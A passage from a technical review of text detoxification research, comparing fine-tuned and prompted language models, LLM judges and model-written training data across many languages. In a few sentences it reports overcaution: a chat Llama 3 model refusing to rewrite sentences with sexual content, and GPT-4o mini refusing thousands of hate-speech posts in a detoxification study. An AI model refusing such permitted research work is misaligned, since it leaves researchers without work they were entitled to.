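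GPT-3.5 also appears twice, once with few-shot prompting and once with tree-of-thought prompting. In the tree-of-thought entry, the model wrote three rewrites and then chose the best based on offensiveness, content and fluency. Raters gave this entry 0.858, slightly less than the 0.890 they gave the few-shot one. Having the model choose among its own outputs avoids using the same metric for selection and grading, but it brought no visible benefit here.

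### How far 100 sentences can be trusted

A different sample of 100 sentences would have given somewhat different scores. For a share p of n sentences, the standard error is

SE(p) = √(p(1 − p) / n)

For mT0-XL, whose rewrites kept the meaning in 90 of 100 cases, this is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03. The human J is a product of three averages, and if their errors are independent, its standard error follows approximately from

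(SE_J / J)² ≈ (SE_STA / STA)² + (SE_SIM / SIM)² + (SE_FL / FL)²

The standard error is about 0.035 for mT0-XL, 0.026 for Kimi and 0.041 for BART. The standard error of the difference between two systems is the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, and the usual 95% margin is about twice that. The estimates below treat every toxicity score under 1 as 0.5, because the overview gives only averages.

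| Difference in human J, English | Size | 95% margin | Larger than the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi over the human references | 0.022 | 0.08 | no |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot, over mT0-XL | 0.058 | 0.09 | no |
| Kimi over mT0-XL | 0.075 | 0.09 | no |
| mT0-XL over BART | 0.106 | 0.11 | borderline |
| Llama 3, best few-shot, over zero-shot | 0.142 | 0.10 | yes |
| GPT-3.5, few-shot, over BART | 0.164 | 0.10 | yes |
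| Kimi over BART | 0.181 | 0.09 | yes |
| BART over Delete | 0.256 | 0.11 | yes |

The ratings therefore don't establish that Kimi or GPT-3.5 rewrites English better than mT0-XL. They are compatible with anything from a lead of 0.16 for Kimi to a lead of about 0.01 for mT0-XL. Even so, they differ sharply from the automatic evaluation, where mT0-XL led by 0.19. Kimi and GPT-3.5 clearly beat the ParaDetox version of BART, which matters because later papers often use that model to represent fine-tuning.

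These margins are probably a little too wide. All the systems rewrote the same 100 sentences, so an unusually hard sample would have lowered most of their scores together. Comparing the systems sentence by sentence would remove some of that shared error and might show whether Kimi or mT0-XL ranks higher.

Disagreement between raters adds another source of error, and some near-identical entries give an idea of its size. The mT5 baseline and a competition entry that also fine-tuned mT5 have almost the same automatic scores on every metric for German and Russian, so their outputs must be very similar. Raters gave them 0.635 and 0.546 in German, and 0.399 and 0.502 in Russian. In English, their ratings differ by only 0.007. Raters gave another English entry 0.735 and BART 0.726, and the two have exactly the same automatic scores. Their meaning and fluency ratings are also identical, however,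 so the organisers may have collected one set of answers for both, which could partly explain the close agreement.

### The fine-tuned judge of 2025

The organisers of TextDetox 2025 replaced the human raters with an LLM judge. Dementieva and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 12,279 human-rated pairs of toxic sentences and rewrites from TextDetox 2024 and an earlier Russian competition. They trained one version to compare toxicity and another to decide whether the meaning is the same, both using the human raters' scoring rules.

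A third version, trained for fluency, labeled everything fluent because 11,295 of the 12,279 examples had the positive label. The judge's J therefore reuses the automatic fluency score from XCOMET-lite, so only two of its three parts are independent of the automatic evaluation.

| English output | Automatic J | Judge STA | Judge SIM | FL (automatic) | Judge J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, zero-shot | 0.688 | 0.992 | 0.995 | 0.904 | 0.893 |
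| MetaDetox: DeepSeek, reranked outputs | 0.742 | 0.981 | 0.995 | 0.915 | 0.893 |
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 0.726 | 0.988 | 0.995 | 0.904 | 0.888 |
| Gemma, fine-tuned | 0.734 | 0.982 | 0.993 | 0.893 | 0.871 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.708 | 0.993 | 0.963 | 0.892 | 0.858 |
| Human references | 0.822 | 0.993 | 0.960 | 0.885 | 0.846 |
| mT0, fine-tuned | 0.727 | 0.976 | 0.965 | 0.893 | 0.843 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.684 | 0.970 | 0.867 | 0.862 | 0.743 |
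| Delete | 0.473 | 0.890 | 0.768 | 0.663 | 0.453 |

The judge reverses the automatic ranking of mT0, GPT-4 and o3-mini, again because it assesses meaning differently. By embedding similarity, o3-mini was the least faithful of the three, but the judge accepts the meaning of 99.5% of its rewrites. GPT-4 also scored below mT0 on similarity, but the judge rates the two equal on meaning and GPT-4 slightly better on toxicity.

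Nine systems score above the human references in English, partly because XCOMET-lite gives the references lower fluency scores than it gives most of the leading systems. If we count only the LLM judge's two scores, the references (0.953) and GPT-4 (0.956) roughly tie, and o3-mini still leads with 0.987.

The margin of error on these gaps depends on how many sentences the judge scored. The overview gives the number as 100 per language, but an average of 100 yes-or-no answers has at most two decimals, and the reported scores have three. Every English meaning score matches a whole number of yes answers out of 600 (0.982, for example, is 589 of 600), so the judge probably scored the full test set. Ignoring variation in fluency, the 95% margin for the gap between o3-mini and mT0 is about 0.02 with 600 sentences and 0.04 with 100. The gap is 0.050, which exceeds both. GPT-4's lead of 0.015 over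 mT0 is within the margin for either number of sentences.

The references and mT0 are nearly tied. Two competition entries have the same automatic English scores as the mT0 baseline, presumably because all three used the same model's output. The judge scored the three at 0.842, 0.843 and 0.847, so its scores vary slightly even on what seems to be identical text.

### How well metrics and judges agree with people

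Protasov and colleagues compared metrics and judges with the human ratings from TextDetox 2024, which cover 16,600 sentence pairs in nine languages. They calculated Spearman correlations, which measure how closely two scores agree on the order of individual outputs.

The 2024 joint score had the lowest correlation with the human joint score (J) in all nine languages. The 2025 formula had the highest in five, and a version without the separate similarity score was slightly better in the other four, including English. English was also the only language where the simple toxicity probability from 2024 agreed with human ratings slightly more closely than the new score, which compares each output with the input and the reference.

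For fluency, ChrF1 had almost no correlation with the human ratings in English and several other languages. XCOMET-lite did better, but most of the LLM judges beat it in languages other than Amharic and Chinese. Still, Dementieva and colleagues found that none of the general models they tested reached a fluency correlation of 0.35 in any language, so they decided not to use an LLM judge for fluency. The highest correlations in their charts are around 0.6 for meaning and 0.7 for toxicity.

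A low correlation is almost unavoidable with these fluency ratings. About 92% of the outputs in the training data were at least as fluent as the original, so a judge that called every sentence fluent would be right about 92% of the time and still have no correlation with the ratings. Human fluency scores also depend on the original, so a clumsy rewrite of an equally clumsy post gets a 1, whereas the LLM judges see only one sentence and are asked whether it is natural. The weak correlations are therefore weaker evidence that the judges have a poor grasp of grammar than they seem.

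The fine-tuned Llama judge had the highest or nearly the highest agreement with human raters on meaning in seven of the nine languages, and the highest on toxicity in five, including English. Protasov and colleagues report that it also had the highest agreement on English fluency. This seems to conflict with the competition overview, which says the fluency version had learned to give only positive answers. The two papers may describe different training runs.

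The judge may agree well with held-out human ratings and still rank new systems poorly. Dementieva and colleagues describe the test data only as a subset of the 2024 ratings, so the same sentences or systems may appear in both the training and test data. The 2025 competition used the judge on newer models that were not among those rated in its training data.

### Whether judges favour polished writing

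LLM judges might give high scores to smooth, polite text even when it isn't a faithful rewrite, which would favor prompted models. Neither competition tested for this directly, but the human raters in 2024 and the LLM judge in 2025 scored four of the same kinds of English output.

| English output | SIM, human raters | SIM, judge | STA, human raters | STA, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 0.96 | 0.960 | 0.970 | 0.993 |
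| mT0-XL, fine-tuned | 0.90 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.976 |
| BART, fine-tuned | 0.82 | 0.867 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| Delete | 0.63 | 0.768 | 0.848 | 0.890 |

The LLM judge gives every system in the table higher scores for preserving meaning than human raters do. The gap is largest for Delete, whose outputs are the least polished, which suggests that the judge's higher scores come more from missing lost content in general than from rewarding style. The gap for Delete is larger than the sampling error of the human ratings, but the gap for BART is not. The comparison for mT0-XL is also approximate, since the 2024 entry and the 2025 baseline may have used different methods to select outputs.

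None of these systems is a prompted model, so the table can't rule out that the judge particularly favors prompted models' writing. The judge's meaning scores for prompted systems are suspiciously uniform. All the English entries that relied only on prompting score at least 0.93, whereas people gave the prompted entries of 2024 scores from 0.71 to 0.95. The newer models could be better, but the judge could also be accepting rewrites that people would reject.

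Fluent rewrites don't always preserve meaning. All of Cotype's English rewrites were at least as fluent as the originals, but raters said 29% had changed the meaning. Rewrites can also preserve meaning despite low embedding similarity. Kimi's SIM was only 0.79, but raters accepted the meaning of 94% of its outputs. It is therefore plausible that o3-mini deserves most of its 99.5% score for meaning, though that would be higher than any system or reference achieved with human raters in 2024.

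XCOMET-lite, which supplies the fluency part of the judge's J and rates o3-mini above the human references, could also introduce a preference for polished text. A simple test would correct only the capitals and punctuation in BART's outputs and score them again. Any rise in the judge's scores would then be due to presentation alone. For o3-mini, human ratings of the same rewrites that the judge scored are missing.

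## Results outside English

TextDetox 2025 is the best evidence on how the two approaches compare outside English because it tested languages both with and without training pairs. In the nine languages with pairs, fine-tuned mT0 beats zero-shot GPT-4 by 0.675 to 0.637 on the automatic J. In the six without, the two score nearly the same, at 0.572 and 0.579. GPT-4's English results poorly predict its performance in some of these languages. In Amharic, Tatar and Hinglish, it scores lower than an unchanged copy of the input.

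### Nine languages with training pairs

The table gives the results Dementieva and colleagues report for each language. The last two columns show J from the fine-tuned LLM judge.

| Language | mT0 | GPT-4 | Delete | mT0, judge | GPT-4, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 0.491 | 0.412 | 0.461 | 0.639 | 0.482 |
| Arabic | 0.715 | 0.603 | 0.611 | 0.791 | 0.686 |
| Chinese | 0.543 | 0.513 | 0.516 | 0.717 | 0.654 |
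| English | 0.727 | 0.708 | 0.473 | 0.843 | 0.858 |
| German | 0.757 | 0.728 | 0.586 | 0.825 | 0.807 |
| Hindi | 0.627 | 0.605 | 0.480 | 0.751 | 0.647 |
| Russian | 0.754 | 0.706 | 0.514 | 0.809 | 0.778 |
| Spanish | 0.696 | 0.708 | 0.603 | 0.764 | 0.800 |
| Ukrainian | 0.770 | 0.747 | 0.581 | 0.770 | 0.723 |
| Average | 0.675 | 0.637 | 0.536 | 0.768 | 0.715 |

On the automatic score, mT0 leads in every language except Spanish. Arabic and Amharic account for more than half of its total lead. Across the other six non-English languages, its lead averages 0.023, about the same as in English. mT0's preference training on the test inputs probably explains little of its lead, since Rykov and colleagues gained only 0.008 from that training under the 2024 scoring.

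The trade-off seen in English also appears in most of the other languages. Of the competition's 15 languages, GPT-4 has higher style accuracy than mT0 in 14 and lower similarity in 13. In Arabic, for example, GPT-4 has a style accuracy of 0.946 against mT0's 0.916, but a similarity of 0.756 against mT0's 0.891.

In English, the LLM judge rated GPT-4's rewrites as preserving the original meaning as often as mT0's. In other languages, it often found that GPT-4 had lost content. It rated 85% of GPT-4's Arabic rewrites as preserving the meaning, compared with 97% of mT0's, and in Hindi the figures were 79% and 90%. mT0's average lead therefore grows from 0.038 to 0.053 under the judge, even though the judge puts GPT-4 ahead in English and Spanish.

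o3-mini declines even more outside English. It shares the highest English J from the judge, 0.893, but averages only 0.676 over the nine languages. Its automatic average is 0.562, not much above Delete's.

### Why GPT-4 fails in Amharic

GPT-4's Amharic score is low because it leaves too much of the toxicity in place, the opposite of its usual problem.

| Amharic output | STA | SIM | FL | J | STA, judge |
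|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the input | 0.730 | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.461 | 0.500 |
| Delete | 0.750 | 0.808 | 0.739 | 0.461 | 0.682 |
| mT0, fine-tuned | 0.836 | 0.772 | 0.737 | 0.491 | 0.878 |
| GPT-4, zero-shot | 0.699 | 0.780 | 0.740 | 0.412 | 0.662 |
| o3-mini, zero-shot | 0.897 | 0.575 | 0.554 | 0.291 | 0.916 |

GPT-4 and mT0 have nearly the same similarity and fluency, so the difference in J comes from style accuracy. GPT-4's style accuracy is even lower than the copy's. This is possible because the 2025 penalty for seeming more toxic than the input can apply to an edit that leaves the insult in place, but never to a copy.

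The judge's toxicity scores also suggest that GPT-4 often failed to remove the insult. Outputs as toxic as their inputs get 0.5, so if none of GPT-4's were more toxic, its average of 0.662 means only about 32% were less toxic, compared with 76% for mT0. The prompted GPT-4o-mini entry is similar, with a style accuracy of 0.659. o3-mini removes far more of the toxicity, but it changes so much of the text that its J is the lowest in the table.

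GPT-4 ranks below Delete in Amharic, but this is little evidence of how well word lists work, because the Amharic list has only 245 entries and Delete scores no higher than the copy. Only mT0 and three systems built on it beat the copy, by at most 0.030, so the automatic J hardly distinguishes a decent Amharic rewriter from one that changes nothing. The judge separates them better, scoring the copy 0.380, GPT-4 0.482 and mT0 0.639.

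### Six languages without training pairs

For the six languages added in 2025, mT0 had to rely on what it had learned from the original nine.

| Language | mT0 | GPT-4 | Delete | mT0, judge | GPT-4, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.760 | 0.780 | 0.518 | 0.793 | 0.865 |
| Hebrew | 0.415 | 0.513 | 0.436 | 0.501 | 0.578 |
| Hinglish | 0.351 | 0.333 | 0.425 | 0.494 | 0.524 |
| Italian | 0.746 | 0.742 | 0.668 | 0.749 | 0.790 |
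| Japanese | 0.582 | 0.637 | 0.441 | 0.711 | 0.779 |
| Tatar | 0.580 | 0.468 | 0.573 | 0.598 | 0.438 |
| Average | 0.572 | 0.579 | 0.510 | 0.641 | 0.662 |

Dementieva and colleagues write that GPT-4 clearly outperformed mT0 on all of these languages except Italian, and they attribute that exception to mT0's training on Spanish. But in their figures GPT-4 leads by only 0.007, and mT0 is ahead in Tatar and Hinglish as well as Italian. Without Tatar, GPT-4's lead would be 0.030.

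In Japanese, mT0 mostly fails to detect the insults. Its similarity score of 0.917 is close to the 0.941 for an unchanged copy, and its style accuracy is only 0.740, compared with 0.926 for GPT-4.

GPT-4 has its largest lead in Hebrew, where mT0 scores slightly below the copy's 0.425. A language model wrote the first drafts of the Hebrew references, which may have raised GPT-4's fluency score (0.769 against 0.705) because that score depends on the reference. This is less likely to explain the gap in style accuracy (0.922 against 0.810).

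The result is the opposite in Tatar, where mT0 does better than GPT-4. The two models remove about the same amount of toxicity, but mT0 scores 0.879 on similarity and GPT-4 scores 0.739. mT0's Russian training may have helped it, because the Tatar sentences come from the social network VKontakte, where users mix Tatar with Russian and borrow many Russian obscenities.

Both models score below the copy's 0.419 in Hinglish. GPT-4's similarity is only 0.530, yet the judge accepted the meaning of 75% of its outputs. GPT-4 may often have switched to plain English or Hindi script, which could lower the embedding similarity without changing the meaning, but the competition overview does not include its outputs.

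The judge again widens the gap without changing which model leads on average. It puts GPT-4 ahead in every new language except Tatar. Its verdicts are less trustworthy here, because Dementieva and colleagues trained and tested it only on human ratings from the original nine languages. In Hebrew, it judged that only 58% of the human references preserved the input's meaning, a lower share than for either model's outputs. The judge may be poor at Hebrew, and the annotators may also have rewritten freely, since the similarity scores imply a cosine of only about 0.62 between the Hebrew inputs and references, compared with 0.82 in English.

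The better prompting systems do well without parallel data. MetaDetox averages 0.609 on the automatic J, above GPT-4 and below the leading entry, a fine-tuned Gemma model with 0.643. On the judge's J, GPT-4o-mini scores 0.718, almost equal to Gemma's 0.720.

### Word lists and translation

A developer without training pairs can also use a list of toxic words. In *Team The Toxinators 2000 at TextDetox CLEF 2025/Multilingual Text Detoxification 2025*, Totok, Ermolaev and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of applying the organisers' lists. One deletes any word that contains a listed string, and the other deletes only the string itself.

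In Japanese, removing strings raised J to 0.636, within 0.001 of GPT-4's score. Deleting whole words scored 0.441, no better than copying. Japanese is written without spaces between words, so the deletion program probably failed to find separate words to match. Removing strings also did much better than deleting whole words in Ukrainian (0.694 against 0.581), but deleting whole words did better in Arabic (0.611 against 0.565).

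Totok and colleagues' competition entry combined mT0 with the lists in Tatar and Japanese. This raised J from 0.580 to 0.617 in Tatar, the highest score of any entry, and from 0.582 to 0.644 in Japanese. In Hinglish they used a list alone and scored 0.449, compared with 0.351 for mT0. The combination makes sense because the lists contain insults that mT0 never learned, but the gains partly reflect the 2025 scoring's leniency towards light edits. On the judge's J, GPT-4 still scores higher than the team's entry in Japanese (0.779 against 0.745) and Hinglish (0.524 against 0.503).

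Even a model that is good at a language needs some training or suitable instructions to rewrite toxic text. Totok and colleagues also tried Spivavtor, a model designed for Ukrainian, with short prompts to paraphrase or simplify. Its best J was 0.338, below the 0.442 for leaving the text unchanged.

Translation is another way to work around the shortage of pairs. The competition's translation baseline translates each sentence into English, rewrites it with BART, and translates it back. It scores 0.696 in Russian but averages 0.342 over the six new languages, below the copy's 0.482. According to the judge, this process preserved the meaning of 24% of the Japanese sentences and 9% of the Tatar ones.

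### Hindi with 400 training pairs

Earlier comparisons outside English used much weaker prompted models. *MultiParaDetox* (2024) extended the ParaDetox method of collecting pairs to new languages and compared prompting with deletion, word replacement and fine-tuned mBART. The candidates for prompting were mT0-large, BloomZ-7b and the original 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which were instructed to make the text more polite but natural. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* cites an earlier study, apparently this one, for BloomZ's poor performance. None of the three models is close to GPT-4 as a general model, so the comparison is now mainly of historical interest.

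Mukherjee, Ojha and Dušek (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?*, tested a wider range of models on English and Hindi detoxification. (They also tested Bengali, but only for changing sentences from positive to negative and the reverse.) Of the 1,000 pairs in each language, they used 400 for fine-tuning, 100 for development and 500 for testing. They fine-tuned the open models by training a small set of added weights. The few-shot prompt they print has four example pairs.

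Their overall score is an ordinary average of three percentages: the share of outputs that a classifier labels non-toxic, the LaBSE similarity, and BLEU. It is not comparable with J.

| Model | English, zero-shot | English, few-shot | English, fine-tuned | Hindi, zero-shot | Hindi, few-shot | Hindi, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 67.7 | 70.8 | – | 66.4 | 66.6 | – |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 64.9 | 66.5 | – | 54.9 | 58.5 | – |
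| Llama 3 8B | 44.4 | 52.2 | 73.0 | 56.6 | 50.7 | 66.1 |
| BLOOM 7B | 41.2 | 46.9 | 70.0 | 57.0 | 57.7 | 64.1 |
| OPT 6.7B | 37.0 | 42.0 | 71.6 | 52.9 | 54.9 | 58.0 |
| Best earlier task-specific model | – | – | 71.7 | – | – | 65.7 |

In Hindi, prompted GPT-3.5, fine-tuned Llama 3 and the earlier task-specific model score within a point of one another. Fine-tuning on 400 pairs brought the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 up to GPT-3.5's level but not past it, whereas in English the fine-tuned model leads few-shot GPT-3.5 by 2.2 points. Examples help GPT-3.5 much less in Hindi than in English.

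The Hindi scores cover a narrower range than they seem to. Several untrained models score almost the same, with about 53% of outputs labelled non-toxic, similarity near 80 and BLEU near 42, for an average of about 58. They probably returned the sentences nearly unchanged. The paper describes similarity and BLEU as comparisons with the input, but copies would then score 100, so the team may have compared outputs with the human references instead. The Hindi toxicity classifier is only 70.9% accurate, compared with 94.8% for the English one, which would explain how so many unchanged sentences could pass as non-toxic.

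If 58 is the score for leaving the text unchanged, OPT, which was trained mostly on English, learned nothing useful from the Hindi pairs, although the same number of English pairs nearly doubled its score. BLOOM, which had Hindi in its training data, gained seven points. Fine-tuning on a few hundred pairs can teach a model to rewrite toxic text, but apparently only if the model already knows the language.

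In one printed sample, GPT-3.5, prompted without examples, rewrote the English version of a sentence but returned the Hindi version unchanged. The English version is an order to shut up until you know what you are talking about, which GPT-3.5 rewrote as "Please refrain from speaking until you have a clear understanding of the topic." Part of the rudeness in Hindi comes from the pronoun *tū*, which is insulting between strangers, and the human reference replaces it with the polite *āp*. Fine-tuned Llama 3 made that replacement but kept the order to "shut your mouth".

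Mukherjee and colleagues also had GPT-4 rate 50 outputs per system from 1 to 5. They conclude that the ratings favour fine-tuned models, but the style ratings for detoxification favour prompted GPT-3.5. In Hindi, GPT-3.5 scored 3.46 without examples and 3.44 with them, compared with 3.22 for fine-tuned Llama 3 and 2.30 for the earlier model. The order is the same in English. GPT-4 may overrate text from another OpenAI model, and there are no human ratings of these outputs to check for this.

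The chat-trained version of Llama 3 8B is missing from the results because it refused the task. It typically replied that it could not detoxify a sentence with sexual content. On ParaDetox, Moskovskiy and colleagues found almost no refusals from a Llama 3 model of the same size, so the prompt or the sentences must have made a large difference.

### Newer models in Tatar

*The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (Alimova, Monogov and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer general models on Tatar, the language in which GPT-4 had trailed mT0 the most. It scored their rewrites of the TextDetox 2025 competition's 600 Tatar sentences and 701 new ones, using the competition's metrics. Each prompt gave detailed instructions in English, including one to change as little as possible, and four Tatar examples.

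The STA, SIM and FL columns give scores for the competition sentences. The OpenAI model is named GPT-5.3 in the paper's text but GPT-5 Chat in its results table.

| System | STA | SIM | FL | J, competition set | J, new set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 1.000 | 0.936 | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.854 |
| Tatoxa, fine-tuned | 0.982 | 0.859 | 0.811 | 0.695 | 0.680 |
| mT0, then Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.951 | 0.811 | 0.805 | 0.640 | 0.642 |
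| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.928 | 0.830 | 0.805 | 0.636 | 0.653 |
| mT0 and word list | 0.843 | 0.873 | 0.820 | 0.616 | 0.598 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.804 | 0.895 | 0.820 | 0.604 | 0.589 |
| mT0, English prompt | 0.778 | 0.879 | 0.827 | 0.580 | 0.537 |
| Word list | 0.777 | 0.896 | 0.825 | 0.579 | 0.585 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.904 | 0.770 | 0.780 | 0.562 | 0.660 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 0.900 | 0.734 | 0.802 | 0.539 | 0.642 |

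All four general models beat zero-shot GPT-4's 0.468 on the competition sentences, though the examples and more careful instructions could account for some of the improvement. GPT-5 Chat removes more toxicity than GPT-4 did (0.900 against 0.789) but has almost the same low similarity. DeepSeek edits very lightly and leaves more of the insults. Gemini has the best balance of the four and beats mT0 by 0.056.

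Alimova and colleagues conclude that proprietary models still do not detoxify text effectively and that deleting toxic words is a strong baseline. They count DeepSeek as proprietary, although it is openly released. The results on the competition sentences partly support their conclusion, since Claude and GPT-5 Chat score below the word-list baseline. On the new sentences, however, all four models beat both mT0 and the word-list baseline, Claude by at least 0.075.

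Spelling may explain part of the reversal. Many people write Tatar online with only Russian letters because they lack a Tatar keyboard. The competition's references keep the original post's spelling, while the new set adds a second reference in correct Tatar spelling for such sentences. A model that corrects the spelling, against its instructions, would then lose fewer points on the new set. The similarity scores of Claude and GPT-5 Chat are 0.08 to 0.09 higher there, while mT0's hardly changes. Alimova and colleagues do not explain how they scored an output when there were two references.

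The team's own system, Tatoxa, has the highest J on both sets. It is a version of mT0-XL trained on 31,218 pairs that the team machine-translated from Russian. For each sentence, it generates 180 candidates, ranks them by toxicity and similarity using LaBSE and a classifier from the same competition, and keeps the best. The general models got a single attempt. Tatoxa's lead of 0.059 over Gemini on the competition sentences, and of 0.020 over Claude on the new ones, may therefore come as much from the selection as from the training.

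The team also tested whether pairs in other languages help with Tatar by further training the existing detoxification version of mT0 on a few hundred pairs from one language at a time. On the new sentences, Tatar pairs gave the highest J, 0.560, but French pairs gave 0.557 and Russian pairs only 0.490. Shared vocabulary therefore doesn't reliably predict which pairs will transfer, at least for a model already trained on thousands of Russian pairs.

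## Language models as writers of training data and as fine-tuned rewriters

Developers can combine the two approaches by having a prompted model write training pairs for a smaller model, or by fine-tuning a large general model directly. Small models trained on model-written pairs have outscored several larger prompted models, and a fine-tuned Gemma 3 had the highest automatic averages in TextDetox 2025. In the nine languages with training pairs, its lead over the best prompted system was tiny, and the LLM judge ranked the prompted system higher.

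### GPT-4o mini in place of the crowd

*LLM in the Loop* repeated the ParaDetox procedure with GPT-4o mini in place of crowd workers, both to rewrite the text and to check its meaning and toxicity. It used this model rather than the larger GPT-4o because GPT-4o mini refused two fewer sentences in a trial of only 20.

A model that checks its own work may miss its own mistakes. The team therefore compared its answers with those of two other automatic methods, a sentence-similarity threshold and a toxicity classifier, using Cohen's kappa:

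κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which two raters agree and pₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.55 for meaning and 0.72 for toxicity, so agreement on meaning was only moderate. The team reports no human check of the pairs.

The resulting corpus had 19,726 pairs. The team trained BART-large on 80% of it, trained a second copy on 80% of the human-written ParaDetox, and tested each model on a held-out 10% of its own corpus.

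| Training pairs | STA | SIM | FL | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Written by GPT-4o mini | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.65 |

The team calls the two corpora comparable in quality. The product of the average scores is 0.58 for the human pairs and 0.62 for the model's, but without fluency it is higher for the human pairs, at 0.82 compared with 0.69. BART trained on GPT-4o mini's rewrites therefore edits much like a zero-shot GPT model, as it did when Khondaker and colleagues trained it on ChatGPT's rewrites.

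These scores aren't comparable with the earlier ParaDetox results. The team measured similarity with LaBSE, and the fluency of 0.71 for the human pairs is far below the 0.89 that Logacheva and colleagues measured for their BART. The test may also be too easy. ParaDetox has several rewrites of many sentences, so a random split can put the same toxic sentence in both the training and test data, and the team mentions no safeguard against this.

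### The ParaDeHate benchmark

The team then applied the procedure to 11,905 posts from four hate speech datasets to produce ParaDeHate, a corpus of 8,276 pairs. GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite 4,103 of the posts at first, but rewrote 474 of them when given a longer prompt. These figures account for every post (11,905 − 4,103 + 474 = 8,276), so apparently no rewrite failed the checks for meaning and toxicity, unless the team counted failed checks as refusals.

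Some of the printed pairs should probably have failed. One post claims that Donald Trump called the politician Maxine Waters "low iq" but forgot to add a string of racist and sexist insults. In the rewrite, Trump "did not include additional negative descriptors", which turns the writer's own abuse into a neutral report. Another post is rewritten faithfully but was hardly hate speech, since it complains about people who agree with everything the writer says.

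BART-large trained on 80% of ParaDeHate was compared with older methods on the test split. The GPT-4o mini row gives the scores of the reference rewrites, which that model wrote, so it also shows how the prompted model performs.

| Rewriter | STA | SIM | FL | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (the references) | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| BART, fine-tuned on ParaDeHate | 0.95 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
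| ParaGeDi | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| CondBERT | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 with altered neurons | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| Delete | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Copy of the input | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

BART performs almost as well as GPT-4o mini, the model that wrote its training data. The product of BART's average scores is 0.53, compared with 0.55 for GPT-4o mini, and its rewrites stay slightly closer to the original posts.

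References written by a language model favour a model trained on similar text, but in this benchmark only BLEU uses them. Without BLEU, BART still beats ParaGeDi on similarity and fluency and matches it on style accuracy. The choice of test posts is a less obvious advantage. The benchmark leaves out the 30% of posts that GPT-4o mini refused to rewrite, so the scores don't reflect how well a model handles them.

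The comparison also lacks the most useful baseline, a BART trained on the human ParaDetox pairs. None of the older methods was trained on ParaDeHate, so BART's lead could come from training on parallel data of any kind. The team could have measured how much the references matter by scoring both versions of BART from the first experiment against both sets of references. The effect of the references could be much larger under the TextDetox schemes, which use the reference to compute J.

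### SynthDetoxM

*SynthDetoxM* offers a harder test, because its developers trained on model-written pairs and scored the results against human references. They prompted nine open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to rewrite toxic texts in German, Spanish, French and Russian. Each prompt contained ten human-written pairs. For every language except French, the team chose them with the score

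1 − (1 − t(x)) / (1 − t(y)) · (1 − SIM(x, y))

where t is apparently the probability that a text is toxic. A pair with t(x) = 0.9, t(y) = 0.1 and a similarity of 0.8 scores about 0.98. The formula therefore favours examples that remove a lot of toxicity while changing little else.

The team filtered the candidates and ranked them by STA × SIM, which left 4,000 pairs per language. The ranking also helped with a fault in Qwen 2.5, which contributed the most pairs but sometimes inserted Chinese text into its rewrites.

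The developers fine-tuned mT0-XL on these pairs and, for comparison, on the 400 human pairs per language from TextDetox. They left out French, which had no human pairs. They also split the model-written data into ten sets, each the size of the human set, and trained a model on each. The table gives J under the TextDetox 2024 scheme.

| Rewriter | German | Spanish | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|
| mT0-XL, 400 human pairs per language | 0.446 | 0.344 | 0.472 |
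| mT0-XL, 400 model-written pairs per language | 0.460 | 0.402 | 0.475 |
| mT0-XL, all model-written pairs | 0.482 | 0.470 | 0.546 |
| Qwen 2.5, ten examples | 0.402 | 0.443 | 0.428 |
| Gemma 2, ten examples | 0.353 | 0.380 | 0.404 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ten examples | 0.394 | 0.341 | 0.357 |
| Delete | 0.362 | 0.319 | 0.255 |
| Human references | 0.733 | 0.709 | 0.732 |

With equal amounts of data, the model-written pairs have a clear advantage only in Spanish. A second table in the paper gives different J values for the same models and shows larger gains, of 0.080 in German, 0.044 in Russian and 0.081 in Spanish. The German gain is especially uncertain, because the standard deviation of J across the ten sets was 0.117.

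The full set of model-written pairs beats the human pairs in all three languages in both tables, but it is ten times as large, so this mainly shows the value of more data. The model also trained only briefly on the smaller sets. Two passes over 1,200 pairs in batches of 16 come to 150 updates, compared with about 1,500 for the full set.

GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred the output of the model trained on all the model-written pairs in 59% of comparisons and that of the model trained on human pairs in 19%. The team showed it each pair of outputs in both orders to reduce any effect of position. It preferred a model trained on just 400 model-written pairs per language to the one trained on human pairs in 58% of comparisons. This is some evidence that the amount of training data alone does not explain the result, although GPT-4o may simply favor text that resembles other language models'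 writing.

The developers suggest that the human rewrites are too nuanced for a fairly small model to learn from. Another possible explanation is the filtering, which selected pairs using the same kinds of toxicity and similarity scores as the benchmark, while human checkers approved the human pairs.

Filtering may also explain why mT0-XL trained on these pairs rewrote less freely than BART trained on GPT-4o mini's pairs. Averaged over the three languages in the second table, 400 model-written pairs per language raised style accuracy from 0.69 to 0.78, while similarity stayed at about 0.87. SynthDetoxM chose each rewrite from several candidates, partly for its closeness to the original, whereas ParaDeHate requested one rewrite of each text from one model. The languages and models also differ, so filtering is only a plausible explanation.

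Further training on the human pairs after the model-written ones made the edits lighter. Average similarity rose from 0.87 to 0.92, and style accuracy fell from 0.84 to 0.70. J rose in Russian, fell in Spanish and hardly changed in German.

### Beating the models that wrote the data

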